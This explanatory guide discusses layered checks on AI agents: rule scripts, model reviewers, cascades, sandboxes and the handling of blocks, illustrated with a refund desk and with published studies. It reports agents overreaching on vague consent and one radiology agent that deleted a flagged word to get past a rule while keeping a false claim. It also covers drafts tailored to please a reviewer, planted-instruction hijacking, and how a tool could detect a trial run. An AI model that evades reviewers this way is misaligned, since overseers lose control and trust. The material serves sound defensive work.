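| Hard block | Stops the action even if the user asks for it | Sending private data to an outside service |
| Soft block | Stops the action unless an exception or an explicit request applies | Force-pushing, which overwrites the shared history of a project |
| Exception | Overrides a soft block | Installing software that the project already lists |
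| Explicit request | Overrides any remaining soft block | "Force-push this branch" |

To lift a soft block, the user has to name the action and the detail that makes it dangerous. "You can force-push" isn't enough, because it doesn't identify a branch. Adding a restriction is easier, and "don't push" will normally get a block. But the reviewer finds these restrictions by rereading the conversation, and in a long session the software may shorten the conversation and drop the message. Anthropic tells users who need a firm guarantee to write a fixed rule instead.

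A company that already has a written policy could paste it into the reviewer's instructions. Kang and colleagues compared this with also adding a checklist that a language model had derived from the policy. With GPT-5.4 as both agent and reviewer, the agent passed 48% of tasks with the policy alone and 58% with both, though the study was too small to establish that the checklist caused the difference. With the checklist alone, the reviewer was too strict. The reviewer blocked 60% of proposed changes, compared with 44% when it also had the policy, which helped it identify checklist items that didn't apply.

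Their reviewer has to mark each requirement as met or not met before it gives a verdict. If it blocks a change, it also has to tell the agent what to do next. Instructions for the shop's reviewer could follow the same plan:

```
Proposed action: refund $48 for order 4417
Policy: refund unless the customer damaged the goods
Evidence: order record, delivery scan, customer's messages
  (the messages are claims, not permission)

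The reviewing model marks each item MET, NOT MET or UNCLEAR and cites the evidence. The first item is that the customer reports a fault, and the second is that the evidence does not show that the customer caused it.

Both MET: approve.
Either NOT MET: block, and tell the agent what to do next.
Otherwise: send to staff.
```

A script has already checked the amount, the date and the owner of the order, so the reviewer only has to assess the damage. It would probably label the overfilled kettle "unclear". If the shop gets many such cases, it should decide whether overfilling counts as damage and add the answer to the policy.

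### Reasoning before the verdict

Auto mode's reviewer works in two stages. The first is fast: the model answers yes or no without reasoning and is instructed to err on the side of blocking. If it flags the action, the same model looks at the same material again and reasons before it answers. Anthropic measured both stages on real actions by its employees, real cases where the agent had overreached, and invented attempts to leak data.

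| | False alarms, real traffic (10,000 actions) | Misses, real overreach (52 actions) | Misses, invented data leaks (1,000 actions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast first stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Full pipeline | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage reviews only the actions that the first stage flagged. It can reduce false alarms, but it can't catch overreach that the first stage missed, and it adds a miss whenever it releases an action that was correctly flagged. By these figures, it released about 95% of the false alarms, reducing them from 850 to 40 per 10,000 sound actions. It also released about 11% of the correctly flagged overreach.

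The 17% is the least certain figure in the table. It corresponds to about nine of 52 actions, and with a sample that small, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

Reasoning helped here because Anthropic used it to re-examine flagged actions. It can hurt when a single stage must raise very few false alarms. In *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) trained a small Llama model to detect unsafe text. With reasoning and its normal settings, the model caught 77% of unsafe texts but flagged 15% of safe ones. Such a model also gives a probability with each verdict, so an operator can require a higher probability before it blocks anything. When Chegini and colleagues raised this threshold until the model flagged at most 1% of safe texts, it caught only 13.8% of unsafe ones with reasoning, compared with 40.0% without it.

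The cause seems to be overconfidence. As the model reasoned, the probability it gave moved towards 0 or 1 even when its conclusion was wrong. It first gave one harmless text a 9% chance of being unsafe, then 99% by the end of its reasoning. No threshold can separate such an error from a correct verdict. Combining the scores from both modes recovered much of the benefit of each.

These models were from 2025 or earlier and judged text, so the effect may be larger or smaller for newer models that judge actions. A team can check by measuring its reviewer's catch rate at the false alarm rate it intends to use, instead of relying on accuracy.

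### Leaning when unsure

Without guidance, a model may lean towards approval. *Beyond Consensus* (2025) tested models as judges of feedback on 366 faulty programs written by high-school students. The models recognised more than 96% of the valid feedback but less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Mohammadi's small Llama model leaned just as far towards rejection, so a designer has to measure a model's tendency before correcting it.

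How readily the model should hold a refund for staff to check depends on what each error costs. Suppose holding a refund costs the shop $3 in staff time, a wrong refund costs it $48, and staff always decide correctly. Holding a refund is then worthwhile if the chance that it is wrong exceeds 3/48, or about 6%. For a $480 coffee machine, the threshold is about 0.6%. Few models can estimate such small chances reliably, so the shop might send all expensive refunds to staff.

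Anthropic leans towards blocking when the reviewer fails. If the review produces no verdict, for instance because the server's check times out, Claude Code doesn't run the action. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, it goes back to asking the user.

OpenAI made the opposite trade-off for a model that reviews code changes. It accepted that the model would find somewhat fewer bugs in return for fewer false alarms, because people bypass a tool that is slow or noisy. That is reasonable when a programmer can weigh the model's comments before acting, but harder to justify when the model is the last check before an agent deletes a database.

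A general instruction to be cautious doesn't prevent auto mode's most common miss. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer correctly identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a user asks the agent to "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed set of code changes), and the agent tries to force-push. The reviewer recognises the force-push as dangerous but treats the request as approval and allows the action. It can also mistake one earlier approval for standing permission. Anthropic tried rewording the instructions, but the drawbacks of every version outweighed its benefits. A refund reviewer could make the same mistake by approving a claim on day 200 because a manager had written "look after this customer".

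### Comparison with people

Anthropic acknowledged in March that auto mode was arguably a step backwards for anyone who carefully reads every request. A later experiment suggests that few people do. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, August 2026) describes the experiment, which involved 1,053 professional testers whom the company paid through a research firm. They worked on coding tasks in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the software replaced one ordinary request for approval with a clearly dangerous command. It changed only the text on the screen, so approving the request did no damage.

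The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%, while auto mode blocked 937, or 89%. Auto mode blocked 800 commands that the testers approved and approved 6 that they blocked. Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after fifty or more requests, while auto mode's rate didn't change.

Anthropic ran this comparison of its own product and used it to justify making auto mode the default. The gap is still too large to explain by chance, and the decline over a session fits the idea that people stop reading. But the testers had less reason to be careful than people working on their own projects, so 13.6% may understate the share an attentive owner would catch. The planted commands also probably had little to do with what the testers had asked for. If so, the study seldom tested the vague requests that cause most of auto mode's misses.

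Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Seriously harmful actions that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence, because users chose their own mode and may have used manual approval for riskier work.

For high-stakes changes to production systems, Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves. The study's results suggest this will work only if there are few enough requests for people to read.

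### Judging effects as well as commands

The text of a command may not show what the command does. For example, "make clean" runs whatever a project's build file lists under "clean", which might delete temporary files in one project and the source code in another. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces Caper, a system that runs each command before the reviewer decides whether to approve it. Caper saves a snapshot of the agent's workspace, runs the command in that workspace without network access, and records the effects. If the reviewer approves the command, Caper keeps the changes. Otherwise, it restores the snapshot and gives the agent the reason for the rejection.

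The raw record of what the computer did has a median length of 62.5 kilobytes, most of it irrelevant. Fixed code reduces this to a report of about 0.9 kilobytes, which lists changed files, attempted connections, output and any passwords or keys that were read. In one test, the agent ran a script that was supposed to check which other software the project needed. The report showed that the script had read a file of credentials and tried to contact outside addresses. Neither the request nor the command would have revealed this.

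Wu and colleagues used two sets of tasks. SABER, which other researchers created, has 682 tasks in which a coding agent can easily cause harm. The second set, which Wu and colleagues built, has 102 tasks in which an ordinary-looking tool secretly deletes or overwrites a file. Each of these 102 tasks also has a harmless version with the same request and command.

| Reviewer | SABER tasks that ended in harm | Hidden-harm tasks that ended in harm | Harmless twins blocked |
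|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.7% | 71.6% | — |
| Auto mode | 14.8% | 62.7% | 3.9% |
| Caper's reviewer without the report | — | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| Caper as an add-on to Claude Code | 10.0% | 6.9% | 2.0% |
| Caper | 6.7% | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Without the report, Caper's reviewer prevented much of the hidden harm but also blocked most of the harmless twins. With the report, the reviewer blocked the harmful command in 84.3% of the dangerous tasks and blocked almost none of the twins. Wu and colleagues also had a model predict the effects from the code. With these predictions, harm fell to 3.9%, but the reviewer still blocked 61.8% of the twins.

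The report added little delay or cost. The reviewer took a median of 3.2 seconds per decision with it and 3.3 seconds without it. Saving the snapshot and recording the effects added about half a second to an approved command and 1.5 seconds to a blocked one. Model fees averaged $0.019 per task with the report and $0.017 without it. The agent on its own cost $0.006 per task, so most of the expense comes from having a reviewer.

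The comparison probably makes auto mode look worse than it is in normal use. Wu and colleagues ran it with a GPT model as the reviewer and a GLM model as the agent, and the hidden-harm tasks involve harm that a reviewer that reads only text can't detect. Caper's lead was smaller on SABER, but still substantial. Other researchers have tested auto mode on requests with unclear targets. A good report also doesn't make up for a weak reviewer. When Wu and colleagues used a less capable model as the reviewer, the report cut false alarms from 53.9% to 4.9%, but 33.3% of tasks ended in harm with the report, compared with 25.5% without it.

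Caper can restore files, but it can't recall a payment or an email, so it disconnects the network during the trial run. A refund agent would need another method, such as a preview from the payment system that shows the amount and the receiving account. Caper also observes only one run, so an attacker could write a program that detects the trial and does nothing harmful until the trial ends. Neither set of tasks included such an attack.

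### Review or enforced isolation

In *Auto mode for Claude Code*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) objected to this kind of review on the day Anthropic introduced it. He doesn't trust AI-based defences against planted instructions because they are "non-deterministic by nature". He would rather run coding agents in a sandbox, an isolated environment that enforces fixed limits on files and network connections. He also noted that auto mode's default exceptions allow the agent to install any software the project lists. Attackers had compromised the LiteLLM package that same morning, and an agent could have installed the malicious version if a project listed LiteLLM without fixing a version.

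A simple calculation shows why even a small chance of failure matters under attack. Suppose that planted instructions make an agent try repeatedly to leak data, and that each attempt has an independent 5.7% chance of passing, which was auto mode's miss rate on invented leaks. The chance that at least one of *n* attempts passes is

1 − 0.943ⁿ,

or 16% for three attempts and 69% for twenty. Real attempts are not independent, since a reviewer that firmly blocks a leak will usually block it again, and auto mode's limits on repeated blocks cut the attempts short. But a sandbox without network access stops the leak on every attempt.

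A test in Anthropic's August announcement offers only limited evidence against Willison's objection. An outside firm, Trajectory Labs, made 720 attempts to hijack each of three Claude models with planted instructions, and none succeeded in auto mode. But even with auto mode's protections off, only 0.09% of attacks on the company's latest models succeeded. The test mainly shows that the agents themselves resisted these attacks, so it can't show much about what the reviewer added.

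The stronger reply is that a sandbox needs upkeep. Anthropic agrees that a sandbox is safe, but someone has to configure it for each new thing the agent needs to do, and any task that needs the network or the rest of the computer breaks the isolation. According to Trębacz and colleagues, when the limits get in the way, users switch the sandbox off or write rules so broad that almost any command can run outside it.

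A sandbox also can't detect harmful actions within its limits. In one of Wu and colleagues' tests, a tool that was supposed to copy a project to another folder also overwrote part of the source code. A sandbox that lets the agent edit the project would allow that. If the agent has to publish code to an outside site, the sandbox must permit the connection, and it can't check whether the code contains a password.

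OpenAI uses its reviewer only when an action would cross the sandbox's boundary. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions at the company, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no review. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and blocked 7. Trębacz and colleagues concede that their reviewer "sacrifices determinism for expressivity" and don't expect such systems to provide firm guarantees. In their tests, the reviewer missed about 10% of invented cases of overreach. A sandbox doesn't lower that rate, but it leaves the reviewer far fewer actions to judge.

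## Combining scripts and model review

The shop can add a model reviewer after its rule layer, but it then has to decide what happens when only one of them flags a refund. If either flag is enough to block a refund, fewer faulty refunds get through, but more sound ones are blocked. Requiring both flags has the opposite effect.

### One objection or two

The shop's rule layer catches 40 of the day's 100 faulty refunds and wrongly stops 99 of the 9,900 sound ones. Suppose the new reviewer catches 80% of faulty refunds and flags 5% of sound ones. Suppose also that its errors are independent of the r

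ules' errors, so it is equally likely to miss a faulty refund whether or not the rules caught it.

When either layer can block a refund, a fault passes only if both miss it. The rules miss 60% of faults and the reviewer misses 20%, so 0.6 × 0.2 = 12% pass. A sound refund goes through only if neither layer flags it, which happens 0.99 × 0.95 = 94.05% of the time. The layers therefore stop 5.95% of sound refunds, or about 589.

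If the system stops a refund only when both the script and the model flag it, it catches 0.4 × 0.8 = 32% of faults and lets 68 of every 100 through. It stops only 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.05% of sound refunds, or about 5.

| Arrangement | Faults that pass | Sound refunds stopped | Block precision | Refunds the model reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules alone | 60 | 99 | 29% | 0 |
| Reviewer alone | 20 | 495 | 14% | 10,000 |
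| Either may block | 12 | 589 | 13% | 9,861 |
| Both must flag | 68 | 5 | 87% | 139 |

The last column assumes that the rules run first. When both the rules and the model must flag an item, this is a cascade, in which the rules check every item and the model reviews only the ones they flag.

If staff spend five minutes on each blocked refund, the "either" arrangement takes about 56 hours of staff time a day and the "both" arrangement about three. The "either" arrangement suits workflows where a miss does serious harm and a block causes little trouble, such as a coding agent that can delete data but can try another command if blocked. The "both" arrangement suits workflows where blocks cause a lot of trouble and the first layer already catches nearly everything.

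The shop's rules catch only 40% of faults, so a cascade that uses them as its first stage can catch at most 40%, however good its second stage is. *NEXUS* (2026) describes a rule-based safety monitor for agents that use tools. In one test, the monitor wrongly allowed six dangerous cases. All six had triggered its rules weakly or not at all, so a cascade might never have sent them to a model.

The shop can also treat different rules differently. Suppose 30 of the 40 catches come from exact comparisons that raise no false alarms, such as checking whether a refund is larger than the amount paid. The other 10 catches and all 99 false alarms come from a word list. The shop can let the comparisons block refunds on their own, like Althoubi's syntax checks, and send the word list's 109 hits to the model, which confirms about 8 of the faults and 5 of the false alarms. The shop then catches 38 faults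 and stops 5 sound refunds, with fewer model calls than if it required two flags every time. If 62 misses a day are too many, it can also send the remaining refunds to the model and accept more false alarms.

### When both layers miss the same faults

A case that is hard for one check is often hard for another. Suppose the reviewer still catches 80 of the 100 faults, but only 70% of the 60 that the rules miss. Then 18 faults pass both checks, instead of the 12 that would pass if the checks missed faults independently. The reviewer also catches 38 of the 40 faults that the rules had already caught, but this doesn't reduce the number that pass. In the worst case, the rules also miss all 20 faults that the reviewer misses, so the rule layer adds only false alarms.

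Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured how often pattern rules and language models miss the same actions. Yang tested 174 rules and four models on 1,119 labelled agent actions, 560 of which should be blocked. The rules missed 13.4% of those 560, and one of the models missed 10.5%. Together they missed 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected if their errors were independent. Two models that each missed 10.5% together missed 5.2%, well above the 1.1% expected from independent errors. Adding the rules to a model therefore reduced misses much more than adding a second model did, although the rules alone missed slightly more than either model.

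Yang also expresses the overlap as a number of independent layers. If the two miss rates are *p*₁ and *p*₂, and *P* is the share of faults that both miss, then

equivalent layers = ln *P* / ln √(*p*₁*p*₂).

Two independent layers score 2. The shop's pair with 18 misses scores ln 0.18 / ln 0.346, or about 1.6. In Yang's data, the rules paired with one model scored between 1.86 and 2.09, and pairs of models scored between 1.22 and 1.44. These scores count a referral to a person as a miss.

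The rules did worse on unfamiliar actions. Yang had tuned them on 300 actions and added more rules whenever another 630 actions exposed a gap. On the remaining 189, which came from a separate collection, the rules missed 52.9% of the dangerous actions. When the rules were paired with a model, the overlap in their misses was about midway between what independence would produce and complete overlap. An organization with newly written rules will probably see results closer to these. The test also didn't include anyone trying to evade the checks.

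A check's accuracy by itself was a poor guide to how much it added to the other checks. Adding rules for cloud services cut the rule layer's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, but those rules caught nothing new when combined with three models, which had already caught the same actions. The crude list of fifty patterns misses most dangerous actions by itself, but it caught a few that three models had missed. The shop will learn more about which rule to write next from the faulty refunds that got past every layer than from everything the rule layer missed.

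Extra layers also add false alarms, though a designer can limit them. In the second *AgentTrust* paper, Yang let a model block actions that the rules had not blocked, but only when the model was confident. On the 630 actions, misses fell from 6.1% to 0.9% and false alarms stayed at 2.1%.

The reviewer's 80% may not hold in a cascade. *Case-Level Verification in Scanner-LLM Cascades* (2026), a study of models that check the output of security scanners, warns that the models' verdicts are highly sensitive to the prompt's wording and to how finely the input is divided. This makes ordinary theory about combining detectors hard to apply. The shop should measure its reviewer on the refunds that the rules send to it, in the form it receives them.

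### A word list in front of a classifier

A cascade works best when its first stage misses almost nothing. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) used a cascade to remove text related to biological threats from the training data for their language models. They wanted the models never to learn the material, so that later tampering would restore little of it.

A language model first extracted 6,178 technical terms from scientific papers on the subject. Documents containing at least two of these terms went to a second stage, where a small trained classifier decided which to remove. About 410 million documents were screened in the main training phase, and 8.4% of them reached the second stage. In a shorter final phase with more scientific text, 9.4% did. The classifier kept nearly half of the documents it reviewed in the final phase, so the two stages together removed about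 5% of that phase's documents.

On labelled test documents, the word list caught 98% of the target texts, but only 44% to 58% of the documents it flagged were targets. The catch rate is less certain for ordinary web pages, because the web pages in the test came from documents the list had already escalated. The test therefore couldn't measure how many relevant web pages the list misses.

| Filtering | Score on hazardous biology | Score on general knowledge |
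|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 56.1% |
| Word list alone, both phases | 29.9% | 55.5% |
| Word list alone, then word list and classifier in the final phase | 30.4% | 57.9% |

Adding the classifier preserved more useful text and hardly weakened the filter, though differences this small could be due to chance. Even with the classifier in both phases, filtering added less than 1% to the compute used for training, because string searches handled most documents.

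O'Brien and colleagues also set the classifier's threshold very low, so that it removed any document scoring above 0.0105 on a scale from 0 to 1. With a threshold of 0.5, it would have removed only 2% of the final phase's documents. If the second stage releases flagged items too readily, the combined system loses the first stage's high catch rate. The same trade-off applies to Anthropic's two-stage reviewer.

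Wrongly removing a biology paper also does much less harm than wrongly refusing a refund, because millions of other documents can replace the paper and no customer needs an explanation.

### Both layers in a simulated radiology department

The most detailed test of the "either may block" arrangement comes from Charité, Berlin's university hospital. In *Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows*, Eminovic, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) built a simulated radiology department in which agents wrote three kinds of record: notes of who had been told about a finding, radiology sections for tumour boards (the meetings at which specialists plan a cancer patient's treatment), and notes of whether a recommended follow-up examination had taken place.

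Three radiologists reviewed 48 invented cases. For 43 of them, the researchers made a second version in which one outside document contained a plausible but misleading statement, such as a transfer letter that put a collapsed lung on the wrong side. None of these statements gave the agent an instruction. Six agents worked through all 91 versions under three sets of checks, for a total of 1,638 runs in October 2026:

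- **Permissions only:** the system checked the agent's access rights and the form of its input.
- **Rules:** eleven scripts also checked, for example, that a cited document existed, was current and belonged to the right examination, and that a claimed event was on record.
- **Rules and checker:** a language model, Gemma-4-31B, also reviewed every write that the rules had passed. It could read all the documents available to the agent, and it looked for overstated certainty, wrong dates, contradictions and omissions.

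A blocked agent received the reason for the block and could revise the action twice. Afterwards, a program without a language model compared the saved records with the radiologists' reference answers. An error counted as serious if it could have immediate consequences for the patient.

| | Permissions only | Rules | Rules and checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with a serious error | 19.4% | 16.7% | 13.2% |
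| 95% interval | 12.7–26.2% | 11.0–22.3% | 8.0–18.4% |
| Serious errors, ordinary versions | 14.9% | 11.5% | 8.3% |
| Serious errors, misleading versions | 25.0% | 21.6% | 17.4% |
| Tasks completed correctly | 60.1% | 63.4% | 64.9% |
| Justified blocks | none made | 71 of 196 (36%) | 191 of 595 (32%) |

Together, the two layers reduced serious errors by 6.2 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 3.0 to 9.5. Adding the checker to the rules accounted for 3.5 points (0.7 to 6.3). The rules alone accounted for 2.8 points, but their interval runs from a reduction of 6.1 points to an increase of 0.5, so they may have had no effect. A second analysis, based on odds, did find an effect, so the evidence for the rules is borderline.

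All of these figures are averages across the six agents, an analysis that Eminovic and colleagues call exploratory. Their planned analysis looked at each agent separately, and every interval for serious errors included zero. The combined benefit is probably real, but its size is uncertain. The choice of agent mattered more than the checks. With permissions only, Claude Sonnet 5.5 made a serious error in 7.3% of runs and GLM-5.3 in 27.1%.

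About two-thirds of the blocks stopped an action that would have been correct. Half of the rules' unnecessary blocks came from a single default, which rejected any claim about a record's status if nobody had written a check for it. Allowlists usually have this weakness, and writing the missing checks should remove many of those blocks. Unnecessary blocks didn't noticeably reduce the number of correctly completed tasks, because the agents could revise and try again. In a hospital that sent each one to a doctor, they would take up more of the staff's time.

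Of the 170 runs with at least one justified block, 41 (24%) still ended with a serious error in the record.

### Plausible errors that pass both layers

One of those runs shows how an error can get past both layers. An automated image analysis had flagged a possible blood clot in a patient's lung, and the hospital's own scan report was still a draft. An outside scan from two days earlier had found no clot. The agent recorded the clot as "definitely absent", described this as a final report and cited the outside scan. A rule blocked the entry because nobody had released a final report. The agent removed the word "final" and resubmitted the rest, and the entry passed both layers.

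The rule had checked the report's status, which was no longer wrong. The model checker was supposed to verify that the sources supported the statement, and the outside scan did show no clot. Deciding that this older scan couldn't establish the patient's current condition required clinical judgment about two conflicting sources. The checker had the same documents as the agent and could make the same mistake.

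The rest of the study fits this explanation. Agents opened the misleading document in 83% of the relevant runs, whether or not they then made a serious error. In those runs, 58% of their seriously wrong statements cited the document. So most of the agents had read the misleading claim and believed it. MiniMax M3, however, often made errors without opening the document.

Eminovic and colleagues repeated the test for two agents with a larger checker, Claude Sonnet 5.5, in place of Gemma. This did not lower the observed rate of serious errors, which occurred in 18.2% of runs, compared with 16.1% with Gemma. The new checker made 135 blocks instead of 240, and a similar share were justified (28% against 32%). The interval for the difference in errors runs from a reduction of 4.3 percentage points to an increase of 8.4, so a modest benefit is possible, but the result gives no reason to expect that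 a stronger model alone would solve the problem.

The researchers suggest that the system should flag any statement that conflicts with another source, require the agent to record uncertainty when sources disagree, and have a person confirm that a task is finished. The last suggestion is particularly well supported, since 55% of serious violations arose when the agent reported completion. In one case, a family doctor's letter repeated the patient's claim that an outside scan was normal, but no scan report was attached. In the recorded run with both layers, three of the six agents still ended with a serious error.

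A refund desk can have the same problem. Suppose a customer attaches a letter in which a repair shop blames a kettle's failure on a faulty switch. A script can confirm that the letter lists the right order, and a model can confirm that it supports a refund, but neither can tell whether the shop saw the kettle. Calling the shop would add new information, while having another model read the same letter probably wouldn't.

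The study's error rates don't transfer to hospitals or refund desks, because its cases were synthetic, in German and limited to text, and it didn't test deliberate attacks.

### Which verdict wins

In the radiology simulation, any objection stopped the action, so the layers didn't need a ranking. Wahi's *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* sets an explicit ranking, in which a rejection by fixed code stands even if a model approves. The paper reports on PROCTOR, a system that rewrites the instructions of other language models, mostly ones that review contracts.

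In PROCTOR, one model diagnoses why an agent failed and a second drafts a change to the agent's instructions. Fixed code then checks the draft. It normally allows at most two edits and one new example, looks for text that would make the agent read files or run commands, and tests whether the instructions still have a valid form. A third model, the Teacher, grades any draft that passes. If the Teacher approves, a coordinating agent applies the change and reruns the test cases. The change stays only if the pass rate hasn't fallen.

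Over about fifty rounds of changes, Wahi recorded 13 rejections or reversions.

| Reason | Number |
|---|---|
| The pass rate fell after the change | 6 |
| The draft told the agent to use tools | 3 |
| The draft added too many examples | 2 |
| The draft replaced a scoring guide with a placeholder | 1 |
| The agent passed a test case that no honest agent could pass | 1 |

The Teacher and the mechanical checks on the text had both passed all six changes in the first row, including one that cut a pass rate from 88.9% to 33.3%. Only the rerun caught them. These cases support measuring what a change does, but they don't show that rules are better than a model at reviewing a draft's text. Drafts that fail the mechanical checks never reach the Teacher, so the log also has no data on how often the Teacher would have approved a draft that the code rejected.

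Some of the other entries are weaker evidence for the gates than they appear. The drafting model's instructions allowed three new examples while the code allowed one, and Wahi acknowledges that both rejections for too many examples are consistent with this mismatch. The table lists the placeholder as a success for the gates, but Wahi writes elsewhere that an automated gate had promoted that draft and only a human audit caught it.

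This field report covers one system, and Wahi ran no comparison without the gates. The report doesn't count good changes the gates rejected or bad ones they missed. All the models came from one family, most test sets had fewer than twenty cases, and each pass rate came from a single run. The report shows that approved changes can do serious damage, but it can't show how much ranking code over models helped.

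Giving a script final authority over a model still makes sense when the script's rule is exact. For example, a model should not be able to release a refund that exceeds the amount paid. The case is much weaker when the rule only approximates what it is meant to catch. Reddy and colleagues' baggage script was wrong in 40 of its 42 blocks, and giving it final authority would prevent the reviewer from correcting those mistakes. A rule should have final authority only after it has a record of correct blocks, and until then it can refer cases to the reviewer.

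A pass from a script should never cancel a model's objection, however good the script is, because it shows only that one condition held.

### One policy applied in three ways

Some disagreements between code and models disappear when both receive the same facts. *ToolGuardian* (Ravindran and Deochake, 2026) compared three ways of applying one security policy: a set of logical rules, a program that adds up risk scores, and a language model (gpt-oss-120b) with the policy in its prompt. Each method decided which of 16 software tools agents could use. Eight tools were harmless, and the other eight were real tools altered to do things such as leak data or delete other people's work.

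The researchers varied how much evidence the three methods received. The next table shows how many of the eight malicious and eight harmless tools each method rejected.

| Evidence | Logical rules | Risk scores | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool's description | 5 malicious, 5 harmless | 5 malicious, 5 harmless | None |
| Description, system activity and effects in a trial run | 6 malicious, 0 harmless | 6 malicious, 0 harmless | 6 malicious, 0 harmless |
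| All of this and the source code | 7 malicious, 2 harmless | 8 malicious, 5 harmless | 7 malicious, 2 harmless |

With only the description, none of the three methods could tell the malicious tools from the harmless ones, because the altered tools kept their original descriptions. With evidence of what the tools did, all three methods scored the same. Adding the source code helped identify one or two more malicious tools, but harmless tools also contained powerful functions, and the risk scores were the most affected by these. The evidence mattered more than the method, although 16 tools are too few to detect small differences between methods.

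In a second test, the three methods had to decide whether an action was allowed as part of a particular task. All three were correct in all 20 scenarios. Ravindran and Deochake had designed the scenarios together with the rules, so the perfect scores mainly confirm that each method implemented the policy as intended.

Removing parts of the policy was more informative. Without explicit rules in its prompt, the language model got 15 of 20 right, wrongly blocking four and wrongly approving one. Without its rules about combinations of actions, the risk-score program got 16 right, and all four errors were dangerous combinations that it allowed. For example, one tool may read a database and another may update an outside project site, but using them in that order can send private records out of the company. A model can't be relied on to supply a restriction like this unless someone has written it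 down.

When the facts and the policy are both explicit, code can apply the policy as well as a model can, at almost no cost per decision, and it can show which rule it used. The model is more useful for turning text into facts, as in *MENTOR*. In the shop, the model could record whether the customer reports overfilling the kettle, and a script could act on that record. Staff could then check the record instead of working out why the model rejected the refund.

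### What happens after a block

A check needs an instruction for handling the actions it flags. The right response depends on how certain the check's result is and whether the agent can fix the problem.

| Response | When it fits | Refund example |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the action for good | An exact rule forbids it and no revision would help | The order belongs to another customer |
| Return a reason and allow a retry | The agent can correct the mistake | The amount is $84 but the customer paid $48 |
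| Warn and continue | The signal is weak or the action is easy to undo | The message mentions a chargeback |
| Send it to a person | The policy or the evidence leaves the answer open | The son may have overfilled the kettle |

A useful reason shows the agent what to change. Yang's *AgentTrust* has 37 rules that suggest a safer alternative. For instance, if an agent tries to let every user of a computer change a file, the system proposes settings that let only the owner change it.

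Repeated feedback can work well. In one radiology run, Claude Sonnet 5.5 tried to mark the investigation of a growing lung nodule as complete. The checker blocked its first attempt, which quoted text that wasn't in the cited report. The second attempt quoted the report correctly, and the checker flagged that the report recommended a biopsy. On the third attempt, the agent dropped the claim that the investigation was complete and recorded the biopsy recommendation.

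The blood clot case went wrong because the reason given for the rejection covered only one fault, and the agent fixed only that one. Each revision should go through every check again. The reviewer should also see the earlier attempt and why it was rejected, so it can judge whether the agent solved the problem or just removed the words that triggered the rule. Anthropic tells its agent, when blocked, to look for a safer method and not to work around the refusal, but the agent may not follow this instruction.

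Warnings provide even less protection because the action continues. Anthropic uses them where stopping would throw away useful work. If a web page or file seems to contain planted instructions, the agent still receives it with a warning attached. The same happens when a second agent returns finished work that looks suspicious. This is reasonable when a later check will examine the agent's next action, but a warning is weak protection when it is the last safeguard before a payment.

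Sending a case to a person counts as a catch only if someone is available and makes the right decision. In Yang's study, one model referred 47 of the 560 dangerous actions to a person, and five of the study's conclusions reversed depending on whether these were counted as caught or missed. The shop also has to decide how to count referrals when it reports its miss rate. If staff approve nearly everything in the queue, as Anthropic's testers did with dangerous commands, many of the referrals are misses because the bad decisions still go through after a delay.

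Retries also give a faulty action more chances to pass, as they do for an attacker. If attempts were independent, submitting every faulty refund three times without correcting it would raise the share that gets past the shop's two layers from 12% to 32%. Rewording the explanation can change a model's verdict, while an exact rule returns the same result each time.

For this reason, the systems limit retries and specify what happens when the limit is reached. The radiology agents could revise a blocked action twice. PROCTOR allows three attempts for each kind of rejection, then abandons the change and restores the last working version. Anthropic's coding agent returns to the user after repeated blocks, or the software ends the process if no user is present.

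A limit doesn't determine whether the checks or the agent was right. In another radiology run, the checks blocked MiniMax M3's summary four times, each time unnecessarily. The agent asked a person for clarification and made no serious error, but the summary never reached the record.

Feedback can also teach an agent to satisfy the reviewer without improving the work. PROCTOR's drafting model keeps the Teacher's objections from one attempt to the next, and Wahi admits that a draft accepted on the third attempt may be better or may only be tailored to the Teacher. The shop can guard against this with a short script that compares each new attempt with the last. The refund can go through the checks again if the agent has corrected the amount or the order number, but it should go to staff if only the explanation has changed.

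## Measuring errors and keeping the checks current

To estimate how often its rules flag sound refunds and how often they miss faulty ones, the shop needs two different samples.

Staff can measure the false alarm rate from ordinary traffic. If the rules flag 139 of the day's 10,000 refunds, staff can examine those and find that 99 were sound. They can't tell how many of the 9,861 refunds that passed were faulty, but this hardly affects the result. If 60 were faulty, counting those as sound would give a false alarm rate of 0.99% instead of 1%.

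To measure how many faults the checks miss, the shop needs a collection of past faults or a set of planted ones, because 1,000 ordinary refunds contain only about ten. To make the planted ones, staff can copy old, sound refunds and change one thing in each, such as the amount, the account or the delivery date. Someone other than the author of the rules should do this, since authors tend to think of the faults their rules already cover.

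A test set made up only of faults is misleading because a guardrail that blocks everything would get a perfect score, as the software company Red Hat points out in a September 2026 guide to testing guardrails. Red Hat's own test used roughly equal numbers of dangerous and harmless prompts. A set of patterns blocked 17% of the dangerous prompts and a small trained classifier blocked 82%, while both flagged 2% to 3% of the harmless ones.

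### Finding what got through

Planted faults show how a check handles mistakes that somebody thought of. To find other mistakes, staff have to label decisions that passed the check, which normally nobody reviews. Complaints may not reveal these mistakes, since a customer who receives $84 for a $48 kettle may well not report it.

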